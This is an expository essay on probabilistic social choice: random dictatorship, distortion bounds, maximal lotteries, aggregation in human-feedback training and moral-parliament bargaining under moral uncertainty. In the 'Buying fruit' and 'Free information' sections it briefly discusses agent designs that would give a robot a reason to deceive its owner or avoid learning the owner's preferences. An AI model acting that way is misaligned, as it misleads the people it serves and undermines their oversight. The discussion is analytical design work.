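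Choosing a shortlist first doesn't allow compromise either. *Strategy-proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences Under Conditional Expected Utility* (Karmokar, Kumar and Sadhukhan, 2026) studies procedures that draw a set of options, from which a later step picks one. If people may hold any beliefs about the later step, random dictatorship is still the only strategyproof and unanimous procedure.

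If everyone expects an even draw from the shortlist, the procedure can also draw two people and shortlist both their favourites. An even draw from that list gives each option the same chance as some random dictatorship would. With exactly three options and at least four people, a wider class of procedures is possible. But Karmokar and colleagues show that no strategyproof and unanimous procedure in this setting shortlists an option that is nobody's favourite.

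### One agent or many people

Since moral theories can't lie, strategyproofness is a weak reason for an agent that is unsure between them to use the sampling rule.

Manipulation can matter if the agent gives each theory an advocate that tries to win, like the networks in Ecoffet and Lehman's Nash voting. A committee with one member arguing for each moral theory might behave similarly.

The sampling rule can also protect against honest mistakes, but in the running example it scores lower than the weighted combination does even with a mistake. Suppose the agent wrongly believes that P1 rates C at 40. The weighted combination then gives C 56 points and switches to A, while the sampling rule is unaffected. On the true ratings, A has a weighted score of 60, and the sampling rule's lottery scores only 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52.

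The case for strategyproofness is much stronger when raters have a stake in the result. A doctor who estimates an unconscious patient's wishes from a database has no reason to expect lies, but one who asks the patient's relatives may have to consider the relatives' own interests. Companies that train language models face the problem on a larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, labellers compare pairs of responses and the company trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening et al., 2025) calls such a process strategyproof if no labeller can expect a better model by answering as if they had different preferences.

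Even random dictatorship is strategyproof only if the weights are fixed in advance. A club member who enrols five friends, or a labeller who opens five accounts, can increase their share of the draw without misreporting any preference.

### How much welfare the draw loses

Computer scientists measure the cost of a voting procedure by its distortion. They divide the total utility of the best option by the expected total utility of the option that the procedure chooses. In the running example, with people's utilities weighted 60 to 40, C scores 80 and random dictatorship averages 52, which gives a ratio of about 1.54. A procedure's distortion is the highest value this ratio can take in any situation. If *W*(*x*) is the total utility of option *x* and *p*(*x*) the chance that the procedure chooses it, then

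$$\text{distortion} = \max_{\text{all situations}} \; \frac{\max_x W(x)}{\sum_x p(x)\, W(x)}$$

The total requires a common scale, and one usual way to normalise utilities is to assume that each person's add up to one. With *m* options, random dictatorship then has distortion of order *m*<sup>1.5</sup>, according to *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023). *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) reports distortion of order *m*² for the best deterministic procedure and √*m* for the best lottery. When there are many options, random dictatorship is therefore better in the worst case than any deterministic procedure, but much worse than the best lottery. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) bounds the best lottery's distortion between 5 and 20 for 100 options. It also shows that with two options, no procedure can guarantee distortion below 3/2.

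Random dictatorship does better if people sometimes mistakenly vote for an option that isn't their favourite. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) assumes that people are more likely to name an option the more they value it, and β measures how reliably they do so. The distortion is then at most *m*e<sup>β</sup>. When β is low, an option that many people value highly gets some votes even if it is nobody's favourite.

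The other common assumption is that people and options are points in space, and that each person wants the chosen option to be close. Metric distortion compares the expected total distance to the chosen option with the smallest possible total. Suppose A and B are two units apart. Nine people live at A, and a tenth lives halfway between A and B but slightly prefers B. The total distance is 1 if A is chosen and 19 if B is chosen. Random dictatorship chooses B a tenth of the time, so its expected total distance is 2.8.

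With *n* people, the distortion of random dictatorship is at most 3 − 2/*n*, so this example is the worst case for ten people. Deterministic procedures can do slightly worse. Suppose five people live at A and five live halfway between A and B but slightly prefer B. The vote is tied. If a procedure breaks the tie in favour of B, the total distance is 15, when it could have been 5. Random dictatorship has an expected total distance of 10. Any deterministic procedure risks this, because the votes would be the same if the people who voted for B were the ones with the strong preference.

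Recent work has found much better lotteries. According to *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (2026), the first lottery with a constant below 3 had distortion 2.753, and later ones reached 2.5, 2.1441 and 2.1248. No lottery that uses only rankings can go below about 2.1126. *Draw, Then Draw* (2026) describes the rule that achieves 2.1441. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives the latest bound as 2.137 rather than 2.1248, but either figure leaves little room for improvement.

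| Assumption | Best without chance | Random dictatorship | Best lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities add up to one | order *m*² | order *m*<sup>1.5</sup> | order √*m* |
| Distances in space | 3 | 3 − 2/*n* | between 2.1126 and 2.1248 |

In large groups, the lotteries with metric distortion below 3 can't be strategyproof if there are at least three options. A procedure with finite metric distortion must choose an option that everyone ranks first, because all the voters could be located almost exactly at that option. The only strategyproof procedures that meet this requirement are random dictatorships, and the one that gives every voter equal odds has the lowest distortion. Requiring strategyproofness therefore raises the lowest achievable distortion in this setting from that of the best lottery to 3 − 2/*n*.

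When each person's utilities add up to one, a procedure can have low distortion without being unanimous, so strategyproofness may add much less distortion. Half the time, the harmonic rule chooses at random from all the options. Otherwise, it draws a person and chooses their first, second or third option with chances in the ratio 1 to 1/2 to 1/3, and so on down the ranking. No one can gain from lying, because a truthful ranking gives the best chances to the options a person prefers. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* describes the rule as nearly optimal when utilities add up to one, but shows that its metric distortion has no upper limit.

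### One model in place of the draw

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that a single model can implement random dictatorship, so an organisation may not need a separate model for each person. Their model repeatedly chooses between two options. Each option has a list of features, such as a patient's age and time on a waiting list, and each person's utility is a weighted sum of them. The model has its own weights, θ, and is more likely to choose the option with the higher weighted sum, with a probability that depends on the size of the difference.

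If α is the difference in features between the two options and σ turns a difference in score into a probability, the model's impact is

$$\psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\alpha \left(\sigma(\alpha \cdot \theta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right]$$

The average impact is the average amount of each feature that the model delivers, compared with tossing a coin. A person's expected welfare is the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by that person's weight for the feature, so two systems with the same average impact give everyone the same expected welfare.

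Random dictatorship draws a person at random and uses the model that is ideal for them. Its average impact is the average of the ideal models' impacts, and Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can match that impact exactly or come as close to it as we like. If there is only one question and 60% of people favour the first answer, the single model gives that answer 60% of the time. With many questions, it need not match the split on each one, as long as it delivers the same features on average. The model has one fixed utility function and chooses by softmax, so the randomness comes from its individual answers instead of from drawing a person.

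Ordinary training on human feedback already does something similar. It pools all the labels, regardless of who supplied them. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if the mix of questions is the same in use as in training, the model has the same average impact as a lottery that answers each question by drawing a labeller and giving the answer that labeller would give. If labellers always choose the option they prefer, and each labeller's share of the labels doesn't vary from question to question, this lottery is random dictatorship. Each labeller's weight is their share of the labels, so whoever recruits the labellers sets the weights.

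Real labellers are less consistent, and this makes pooled training manipulable. A labeller with a slight preference for one response might honestly choose it 60% of the time. The more often the labeller chooses it, the further the model moves towards that preference, so the labeller gains most by choosing it every time. This gain shrinks quickly as honest choices become more consistent. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a different training method, based on medians of the labellers' estimated preferences, that is approximately strategyproof.

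Like random dictatorship, a majority vote on each question is strategyproof in this setting, because people's utilities add up across questions and a false vote on one can't improve the result on another. Gibbard's theorem doesn't rule this out, since it applies only when people can have a wider range of preferences.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that random dictatorship has unbounded distortion here, whatever the odds. The problem arises when a few people care a lot about one option and the majority slightly prefers the other. Suppose one person values A at 9.1 and B at 0, while nine others each value B at 1 and A at 0. A has the higher total, 9.1 to 9, but a draw with equal odds chooses B 90% of the time. The result sounds worse than it is because they measure welfare relative to a coin toss. A coin toss averages 9.05 and the draw averages 9.01, so the draw's welfare is negative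 on their measure, even though it achieves 99% of the best total.

They then used real choices in four areas to estimate the loss. In the kidney data, people chose which of two patients should receive a transplant, and in the food data, they chose where a charity should send donations. The Moral Machine is an online survey about whom a self-driving car should save. In Community Alignment, 2,387 people compared language models' responses. The table gives the share of the best possible welfare, again measured from a coin toss, that random dictatorship with equal odds would lose. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on each side of a question, so a margin of 0.66 is a split of 83% to 17%.

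| Data | Majority margin | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | 0.41 | 41.8% |

Wojtowicz and colleagues describe these losses as limited, and they are far from the worst case, but 42% is a large loss to accept for strategyproofness. In return, when people chose consistently, welfare varied less between them than under pooled training or under the model with the highest total welfare. Some people in the Community Alignment data still did worse than they would have with a coin toss.

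The Moral Machine figure is the least certain. Its estimated preferences predicted only 60% of people's other choices, compared with 88% for kidneys, and errors in the estimates can make people appear to disagree more than they do. All four figures also depend on the common scale used to compare people's preferences. The estimates treat someone who chooses more consistently as having stronger preferences, so a person who cares a great deal but finds the choices difficult counts for less.

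## Lotteries that follow the majority where there is one

Under the sampling rule, an agent with 60% confidence that A is better than B still chooses B 40% of the time. A maximal lottery follows the majority instead, so it always chooses A. With more options, it always chooses the Condorcet winner, the option that beats each of the others in a confidence-weighted majority comparison, if there is one. It randomizes only when there is no Condorcet winner.

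### A game between two lotteries

The margin of option *x* over option *y*, written *M*(*x*, *y*), is the total confidence in candidates that prefer *x* minus the total confidence in candidates that prefer *y*. Imagine a game in which two players each name an option, and the player whose option has the positive margin wins that amount from the other. The game is zero-sum, because one player's gain is the other's loss. A player can also choose by lottery. A lottery *p* is maximal if, on average, it never loses to any lottery *q*:

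$$\sum_{x,y} p(x)\, q(y)\, M(x,y) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } q$$

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that at least one such lottery always exists. Brandt (2017), in *Rolling the Dice*, credits the idea to Germain Kreweras (1965) and to Peter Fishburn, who rediscovered it and studied it in detail in 1984.

In the running example, P1 prefers A to both B and C, and P2 prefers both to A. A therefore has a margin of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 over each. A player who names A beats one who makes any other choice, so the maximal lottery always picks A.

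If the three rankings in Condorcet's cycle get equal confidence, each option beats one rival by a margin of 1/3 and loses to the other by the same margin. The game is then the same as rock, paper, scissors, and the only maximal lottery gives each option a 1/3 chance.

The chances change if the agent's confidence is uneven. Suppose it has 40% confidence in A over B over C, 40% in B over C over A, and 20% in C over A over B. A beats B by 0.2, B beats C by 0.6, and C beats A by 0.2. In a cycle of three, each option's chance is proportional to the margin between the other two, so A gets 60% and B and C get 20% each. The sampling rule would give A and B 40% each and C 20%.

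Linear programming can find a maximal lottery quickly, even with many options. It is much harder to compute the exact chances under random serial dictatorship, the version of the sampling rule that redraws to break ties. There is usually only one maximal lottery, but an exact tie can produce several. For example, if an agent is evenly split between two options, every lottery over them is maximal.

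Maximal lotteries can favour a compromise, although they don't in the running example, where P1 alone has more than half the confidence. Suppose three equally likely candidates rank A, B and C first, respectively, and all rank D second. D beats each of the others by two to one, so the maximal lottery always chooses D, while the sampling rule never does. But the maximal lottery depends only on the rankings, so it chooses D whether the candidates rate it at 99 or at 1.

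### Merged groups and duplicated options

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, showed that two conditions single out maximal lotteries. One of them, population-consistency, requires that if two separate groups would each choose the same lottery, the combined group may choose it too. For an agent unsure which moral theory is correct, the groups could be religious and secular theories. If the same lottery is right whichever group contains the correct theory, it should still be right when the agent doesn't know which group that is.

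Options are versions of each other if every candidate ranks them next to each other. Composition-consistency requires that adding a version of an option not change the chances of unrelated options, and that the versions divide their joint chance as they would if they were the only options.

The sampling rule meets the first condition but not all of the second. Suppose half of a club wants a beach holiday, and the other half wants one of two mountain resorts:

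| Share of members | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | beach, first resort, second resort |
| 1/6 | first resort, second resort, beach |
| 1/3 | second resort, first resort, beach |

If the two mountain resorts were the only options, two thirds of the members would choose the first, so it should get two thirds of the resorts' combined chance. But the sampling rule gives the first resort a 1/6 chance and the second 1/3, because the rule ignores which resort the beach-lovers prefer. A maximal lottery never chooses the second resort.

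The Borda count also meets the first condition, but adding versions of an option can change its winner, as it did when Sophie could flip the switch to the left or to the right. Maximal lotteries avoid that problem without requiring a judgement of how large each option is. No rule that works without chance can meet both conditions.

The theorem also assumes some milder conditions, for example that small changes in the electorate don't cause arbitrary jumps in the result. It describes an electorate by the fraction of voters with each ranking, which has the same form as a confidence distribution. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) proves the theorem for electorates with a whole number of voters and shows that it needs an unlimited supply of possible options. With a limited supply, other rules can meet both conditions, although the lotteries they choose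 are still approximately maximal.

Maximal lotteries would seldom have to choose at random in political elections, since most studies find a Condorcet winner. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with 15 voters in which a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options and 59% of the time with fifty. Moral theories may not disagree in the same patterns as voters, so these figures are only a rough guide for an agent choosing between theories.

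### The price of meeting Arrow's conditions

Brandl and Brandt derive maximal lotteries from Arrow's Pareto and independence conditions, but they give up transitivity and restrict what the candidates can prefer. Each candidate must prefer one lottery to another exactly when the first is more likely to produce the better of the two outcomes.

This is a severe restriction. In the running example, P1 would give up C for a lottery with a 51% chance of A and a 49% chance of B, although, given its utilities, it should do so only if the chance of A is at least 80%. A candidate of this kind would also accept a 49% risk of death for a 51% chance of a slightly better meal. Brandl and Brandt prove that the restriction is unavoidable if there are at least four options, the procedure treats candidates equally, and the candidates can rank the options in any order.

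Even a candidate with a perfectly orderly ranking can then have circular preferences over lotteries. Suppose it ranks gold over silver over bronze over nothing, and compares three prizes:

- Bronze for certain is better than a 40% chance of gold, because it wins 60% of the time.
- A 40% chance of gold is better than a 60% chance of silver. It wins 40% of the time and loses only when the gold fails and the silver comes, which happens 60% × 60% = 36% of the time.
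- A 60% chance of silver is better than bronze for certain, because it wins 60% of the time.

Brandl and Brandt reply that circular preferences needn't prevent a rational choice. If every mixture of the options is available, at least one mixture is unbeaten, and someone who picks it has no reason to trade it away in a money pump. This reply is less helpful to an agent that receives offers one at a time.

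If the candidates' preferences take this form and there are at least five options, Arrow's two conditions allow any fixed positive weights. An agent could therefore weight the candidates by its confidence in them. The result is a weighted sum, as in Harsanyi's theorem, but it counts pairwise wins without measuring the strength of each candidate's preferences.

The lottery's probabilities can also serve as shares of something divisible. In Brandl and Brandt's example, 100 delegates must divide a tax budget, and their majority preferences form a cycle. The maximal lottery puts a weight of 1/6 on each of two proposals and 2/3 on a third. Instead of drawing lots, the delegates can average the proposals with those weights, which gives 25% of the budget to education, 26.7% to transport, 30% to health and 18.3% to the military. This method assumes that extra spending on a department is never less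 valuable than earlier spending.

### What maximal lotteries give up

By Gibbard's theorem, maximal lotteries can't be strategyproof, because they never choose an option that everyone ranks below another and they aren't random dictatorships. Suppose three club members have Condorcet's rankings, and the first rates A at 100, B at 80 and C at 0. If this member reports honestly, each option has an equal chance of winning, which is worth 60 to the member. If the member falsely ranks B over A, B beats both other options and wins for certain, which is worth 80.

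According to Brandt, a much weaker guarantee holds: nobody can lie to get a lottery whose every possible result they prefer to every possible result of the honest one. The lie for B does not violate this guarantee, because the honest lottery might have produced A.

Maximal lotteries also violate regularity, the condition that adding an option never raises the chance of an existing one. If A and B are the only options in Condorcet's case, A wins for certain, but adding C raises B's chance from zero to 1/3. Maximal lotteries do meet the weaker condition that removing an option with no chance of being chosen leaves the lottery unchanged.

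The most serious loss for a club may be that a minority can be powerless, since 49% of the members never get their way if the other 51% always agree. This matters less to an agent with several guesses about one correct preference, because when it chooses between two options, following the majority of them gives it the best chance of being right.

In return, maximal lotteries are more efficient than random serial dictatorship. In the earlier example of four people with ties, random serial dictatorship was worse for everyone than a coin toss between A and B. Every maximal lottery in that example is a mixture of A and B. In general, no other lottery is better for everyone than a maximal lottery under all the utilities that fit their rankings, though another lottery can be better for everyone under their actual utilities.

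### Buying fruit for someone else

*Maximal lotteries for value learning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that a robot should use maximal lotteries when it is unsure what its owner wants. The owner's possible utility functions serve as the voters and the robot's policies as the options. The robot chooses as if it were competing against another robot in an identical world, where the winner is whichever produces the better outcome according to the owner's true utility function. It picks a policy that no rival can beat more than half the time.

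Suppose the owner likes only one of apples, bananas and oranges, and the robot thinks each is equally likely. It can buy ten of one kind or a basket with one of each. The basket beats ten apples if the owner doesn't like apples, which has a probability of two thirds. It has the same probability of beating ten bananas or ten oranges, so the robot buys the basket.

The basket is a poor purchase on average. It always contains one piece of fruit that the owner likes, while ten pieces of one kind include an average of 10/3, or about 3.3, that the owner likes. A weighted combination and the sampling rule would both select ten of one kind. The sampling rule does better here than the maximal lottery because it uses less information about the rankings. The basket's only advantage is that the owner is sure to get a piece they like.

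The proposal applies to ordinary gambles in the same way. The robot prefers $10 for certain to a 10% chance of $1,000, because $10 is the better outcome 90% of the time. It also prefers a 60% chance of $101 to $100 for certain, accepting a 40% risk of getting nothing in order to gain one extra dollar, so caution alone doesn't explain its choices.

The general rule follows from counting wins. Suppose one gamble gives the larger sum with probability *x*, and an independent gamble gives the smaller sum with probability *y*. The first wins with probability *x*, and the second wins with probability (1 − *x*)*y*, so the robot prefers the first when

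$$x > (1-x)\,y, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad x > \frac{y}{1+y}$$

This violates the Independence axiom. If we halve both chances in the last example, the robot chooses between a 30% chance of $101 and a 50% chance of $100. It would now choose the first only if the chance of $101 were above 1/3, so it switches to the second.

The post's objection to comparing expected utilities instead of outcomes is that the expectations would have to come from someone's beliefs. Using the robot's beliefs would give it a reason to delude itself, and using the owner's would give the robot a reason to deceive the owner. The change also wouldn't help with the fruit, where the only uncertainty is about what the owner likes. If the robot repeats the same gamble many times and compares only the totals, its choices approach those that maximise expected utility.

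### Free information

The post proves that the robot never has a reason to refuse free information about its owner's preferences. Suppose the owner may turn on a switch, with a probability that depends on the owner's utility function. The robot has one unbeaten policy for when it knows the switch is on and another for when it knows the switch is off. Then looking at the switch and following the matching policy is also unbeaten.

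To see why, take any rival policy. When the switch is on, the rival can't beat the first policy more often than it loses to it. When the switch is off, the same is true against the second policy. So across both cases combined, the rival can't win more often than it loses.

The post contrasts this with designs that give an agent a reason to avoid learning what its owner wants. In its example, an agent doesn't know whether it should bake cakes or cause deaths, and it can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. The maximal-lottery robot asks, but a badly designed agent may avoid asking if the answer could leave it with the goal that is harder to score well on.

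However, an agent that maximises expected utility on a common scale never refuses free information either, and the maximal-lottery robot may give up too much for information. Suppose asking the owner meant giving up eight of the ten pieces of fruit. The robot would still ask, because it could then buy two pieces of the right kind, which beats the basket every time and ten apples two thirds of the time. It would end up with two good pieces when it could have had 3.3 on average.

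A commenter on the post objected that the proposal assumes the hardest part of the problem is already solved. The theorem takes as given how likely each kind of owner is to turn on the switch. But everything a person does is evidence about what they want, and the robot needs a correct way to interpret it. If its designers leave that out, the robot may learn an interpretation that works during training but isn't what they intended. The commenter thought maximal lotteries could still be useful for smoothing out errors in a method that was already nearly right.

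This objection applies equally to sampling and weighted combinations, which also need sensible weights. The fruit basket is a problem more specific to maximal lotteries.

### Training a language model against itself

When companies train a model on human feedback, they usually fit a score to each response and then train the model to score highly. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that the standard method ranks responses by their Borda counts, given enough data and no limit on which scores are possible. A response scores well if people often prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative. A model that always gives the highest-scoring response therefore gives the Borda winner, whereas the earlier comparison between pooled training and random dictatorship was about a model that answers by softmax.

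Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, propose aiming for a maximal lottery instead. They show that an existing method, Nash learning from human feedback, already does this in theory. It trains a model to produce responses that people prefer to those of any rival model. In practice, the model trains by competing against itself. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) describes the method's match with a maximal lottery as exact in the limit where regularisation, the penalty that keeps a model close to its original version, shrinks to zero. With the penalty, the result also depends on the original model.

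Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested both approaches on copies of Gemma 2, a small language model from Google. They asked it to choose a favourite colour and trained it on 2,048 simulated comparisons from each of three populations:

| Simulated population | Standard training | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| 2 rank red, green, blue; 3 rank blue, red, green | almost always red | almost always blue |
| The same people, without green | almost always blue | almost always blue |
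| A Condorcet cycle over the three colours | one arbitrary colour | each about a third of the time |

In the first population, red wins the Borda count even though three of the five people like blue best. Removing green, which nobody ranks first, changes the result of standard training but not of self-play. These tests confirm the theory in a very simple setting, with three one-word answers. They give little evidence of how well self-play finds a maximal lottery among all the paragraphs a model could write.

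Maximal lotteries also have a good welfare guarantee when people's choices are noisy. Let η measure how reliably people choose the response they value more. Halpern and colleagues report that, for large η, a maximal lottery has distortion of at most about η/2, the best possible for any method that sees one comparison per person. Standard training without regularisation has a worst-case distortion of at least about η, and the known upper bound on that distortion grows as η².

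Composition-consistency protects against exact copies of a response, but not against near-copies. Language models produce many responses that differ by only a few words, and people may compare these slightly differently with other responses. Suppose response X narrowly beats Y. Adding a reworded X that narrowly loses to Y but narrowly beats the original creates a cycle. If the three margins are equal, Y's probability rises from zero to a third, however small the margins are.

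### When one lottery serves some groups badly

A maximal lottery uses margins for the whole population, so it can perform badly for a group within it. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, found this in data from LMArena, a website where people compare two language models' responses and vote for one. With all the votes combined, the maximal lottery put all its probability on one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. But when they divided the votes by the language of the prompt, Gemini did noticeably worse for some languages. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, two voters from different language groups had a 42% to 47% chance of belonging to groups with opposite majorities.

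Khalaf and colleagues propose robust lotteries, which allow for uncertainty about how much weight each group should have. If *W* is the set of weightings the agent considers possible and *M*<sub>w</sub> gives the margins under weighting *w*, a robust lottery has the best worst-case margin:

$$\max_p \; \min_{w \in W} \; \min_y \; \sum_x p(x)\, M_w(x,y)$$

In the running example, suppose P1's weight could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, with P2 getting the rest. Always choosing A does worst when P1 has 40%, because A then wins only 40% of comparisons with B. The robust lottery gives A a 75% chance and B 25%, which raises the worst-case win rate to 42.5%. If P1's weight could be anything from 0 to 100%, the robust lottery would choose A or B with equal probability. The robust lottery still never chooses C, because it uses the same majority comparisons as an ordinary maximal lottery.

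When Khalaf and colleagues allowed for every possible weighting of the languages in the LMArena data, the lottery spread across four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. On votes held back for testing, the worst-served group's win rate rose, while the best-served groups' win rates fell slightly. The gap between the win rates on the original and held-back votes also shrank, from about 6% to 2%.

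Robust lotteries are still easy to compute when the uncertainty is about group weights, but with three or more options they violate population-consistency, one of the two conditions that single out maximal lotteries. They also depend on the choice of groups. For example, dividing LMArena's voters by language protects speakers of less common languages but not minorities within each language.

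## Influence in proportion to confidence, without a common scale

Under a maximal lottery, a candidate with 49% of the agent's confidence may never decide anything. Under the sampling rule, it decides 49% of the time. This is the main argument for drawing among moral theories at random, and it has three premises:

1. Some moral theories share no common scale, so the agent can't weigh what is at stake on one against what is at stake on another.
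2. Each theory should still have influence in proportion to the agent's confidence in it.
3. A draw weighted by confidence gives every theory that much influence, and requires only the option that each theory ranks first.

In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd supports the first premise with two versions of utilitarianism, one that maximizes total happiness and one that maximizes average happiness. Suppose a unit of total happiness counts as much as a unit of average happiness. If the population grows from 6 billion to 24 billion while average happiness halves, the gain on the total view is 12 billion times the loss on the average view. An exchange rate of 12 billion to one would make the gain and the loss equal. But at that rate, adding one billion people to the original 6 billion while lowering average happiness by 0.1% would matter about 80 times as much on the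 total view as on the average view. Lloyd thinks no rate is plausible in every case. This doesn't quite prove that the theories share no scale, since two theories that share one can still disagree about how much a choice matters.

MacAskill and colleagues describe two versions of utilitarianism that seem to share a common scale. They differ only over whether animals count, so saving a human life seems to be worth the same on both. Lloyd replies that human welfare may matter more on the version that counts only humans. The argument for sampling needs only some theories to lack a common scale, but ignoring a scale that does exist has a drawback. A sampling agent would act exactly as before if its confidence moved from one theory to a version of it on which everything matters a hundred times as much.

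Proportional influence is harder to defend for moral theories than for members of a club, who each have a claim to a say. If only one theory is correct, an agent that always follows the most likely theory acts on the correct one more often. Lloyd mentions a similar habit among investors, who often put four fifths of their savings into bonds when offered four bond funds and one stock fund, and four fifths into stocks when offered four stock funds and one bond fund. Lloyd considers this irrational but finds that the intuition that moral theories should have proportional influence survives reflection much better. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, add that some large donors already divide their money roughly in proportion to their confidence in different theories, which makes the practice important but doesn't justify it.

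The third premise is simple arithmetic. A theory with 0.1% of the agent's confidence adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the chance of any option, whether the stakes under that theory are trivial or infinite. It therefore can't dominate the decision as it could in a weighted sum, and splitting it into variants doesn't change its total share.

### When little is at stake on the winning theory

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes someone who is 60% confident that eating meat is fine and 40% confident that it is as bad as cannibalism. This person likes meat only slightly more than vegetarian food. A sampling agent in this position would eat meat 60% of the time, for a trivial gain in pleasure.

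The sampling rule also ignores how much a choice matters compared with other choices on the same theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that stakes can be high or low in this sense. On the permissive theory, dinner matters less than most of the choices a person makes, while on the other theory it is among the worst things a person could do. A defender of sampling could reply that stakes can't be compared between theories without a common scale, but comparisons within a theory don't need one.

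The usual reply is to let the theories bargain before the draw, so that each can trade influence over lower-stakes choices for influence over higher-stakes ones.

### The moral parliament

Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, proposed that an agent should imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's confidence in it. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops this idea and recommends proportional chances voting. The delegates first negotiate, and can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, suggest new options or agree on a compromise. Each delegate then votes for one option, and an option's chance of winning is its share of the votes. Without the negotiation, this would be the sampling rule.

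In the running example, P1 has 60 delegates and P2 has 40. If they all vote for their favourites, the lottery is worth 60 on P1's scale and 40 on P2's. C is worth 80 on both scales, so all 100 delegates have a reason to vote for C. They can agree on C without knowing how a point under P1 compares with a point under P2.

In Newberry and Ord's main example, Kira's Dinner, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. Three of her four moral theories are utilitarian, and they differ over whether to count only humans, all vertebrates, or all animals including clams. The fourth forbids eating pork.

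| Theory | Delegates | Options it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Human welfare | 40 | Pork pie |
| Vertebrate welfare | 30 | Linguine |
| Animal welfare | 10 | Curry |
| No pork | 20 | Linguine or curry |

If Kira follows her most likely theory, she orders the pie. If she picks the option most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine. If she draws a theory, and draws again to break the tie under the fourth theory, she has a 40% chance of ordering the pie, a 47.5% chance of the linguine and a 12.5% chance of the curry.

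Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly choose the curry. Sixty delegates strongly oppose the pie, the ten for animal welfare also strongly oppose the linguine, and nobody strongly opposes the curry. This is a judgement about how the delegates would negotiate, and it is doubtful if dinner is the only motion. Curry is the worst option for the 40 human-welfare delegates, and they can secure a 40% chance of pie by voting for it. They would give way only in return for votes on something that matters more to them, such as which charity Kira supports. The result depends on how many decisions the parliament considers together.

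Newberry and Ord also argue that a parliament can find compromises that a weighted sum misses. Suppose C were worth only 45 under both P1 and P2. No set of weights would select C, because either A or B would always score at least 50. Newberry and Ord think C might still be right if A is barely conscionable on one theory and B on the other. But delegates who maximise expected utility wouldn't agree to C under proportional chances voting. The values of any lottery between A and B under P1 and P2 add up to 100, while C's add up to 90, so at least one side would do better by refusing C. Only a parliament with different rules, or with delegates who dislike risk, could choose C.

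### Bargaining for a lottery that never happens

A lottery can select an option that almost every delegate rejects. To avoid this, Bostrom suggested a trick that Newberry and Ord adopt. The delegates negotiate and vote as if a lottery will decide, but the agent takes the option with the most votes. Real politicians would soon notice, but because these delegates are imaginary, we can assume they never find out.

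The trick works well if the delegates have agreed on a compromise, since the lottery would have chosen it anyway. If they can't agree, influence is no longer proportional to confidence. With only A and B available, P1's 60 delegates win every time, and the agent's 40% confidence in P2 makes no difference. Newberry and Ord say the trick still prevents a tyranny of the majority, but this is true only when the majority has something to gain from a deal.

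The trick also brings back a version of the splitting problem, as a reader of Bostrom's post pointed out. Suppose ten theories with 8% confidence each regard option X as terrible, but each slightly prefers a different alternative to the rest. An eleventh theory, with 20%, favours X. Delegates who expect a lottery have little reason to unite behind one alternative, so X wins with 20 votes to 8 for each of the others. The agent does something it is 80% confident is terrible, whereas a real lottery would have chosen X only 20% of the time.

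### Nash bargaining between theories

Newberry and Ord leave the outcome of the negotiation to judgement. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace it with a formula based on the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining from 1950. The agent chooses the option or lottery *x* with the highest value of

$$\prod_i \left(u_i(x) - d_i\right)^{c_i}$$

Here *d*<sub>i</sub> is the utility that theory *i* assigns to the fallback point, the outcome if the theories reach no agreement. The chosen option must have at least this utility under every theory. Multiplying all of one theory's utilities by ten multiplies the whole product by the same factor for every *x*, so the choice stays the same and no common scale is necessary. Splitting a theory into identical variants also has no effect, because the factors for two variants with 30% each multiply to give the same result as one theory with 60%.

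Since the theories aren't really bargaining, nothing determines what would happen if they failed to agree. One natural fallback is random dictatorship. In the running example, this gives P1 a fallback value of 60 and P2 one of 40. C improves on these by 20 and 40, and the formula selects C with certainty. If C weren't available, no agreement could improve on random dictatorship for both theories, so the agent would sample, choosing A 60% of the time and B 40%.

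Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also consider using each theory's worst outcome as its fallback. In the running example, the agent then chooses C for certain when its confidence in P1 is between 20% and 80%, as it would with a weighted combination. The two methods differ outside that range. At 90% confidence in P1, the agent chooses A under the weighted combination but tosses a coin between A and C under the bargain.

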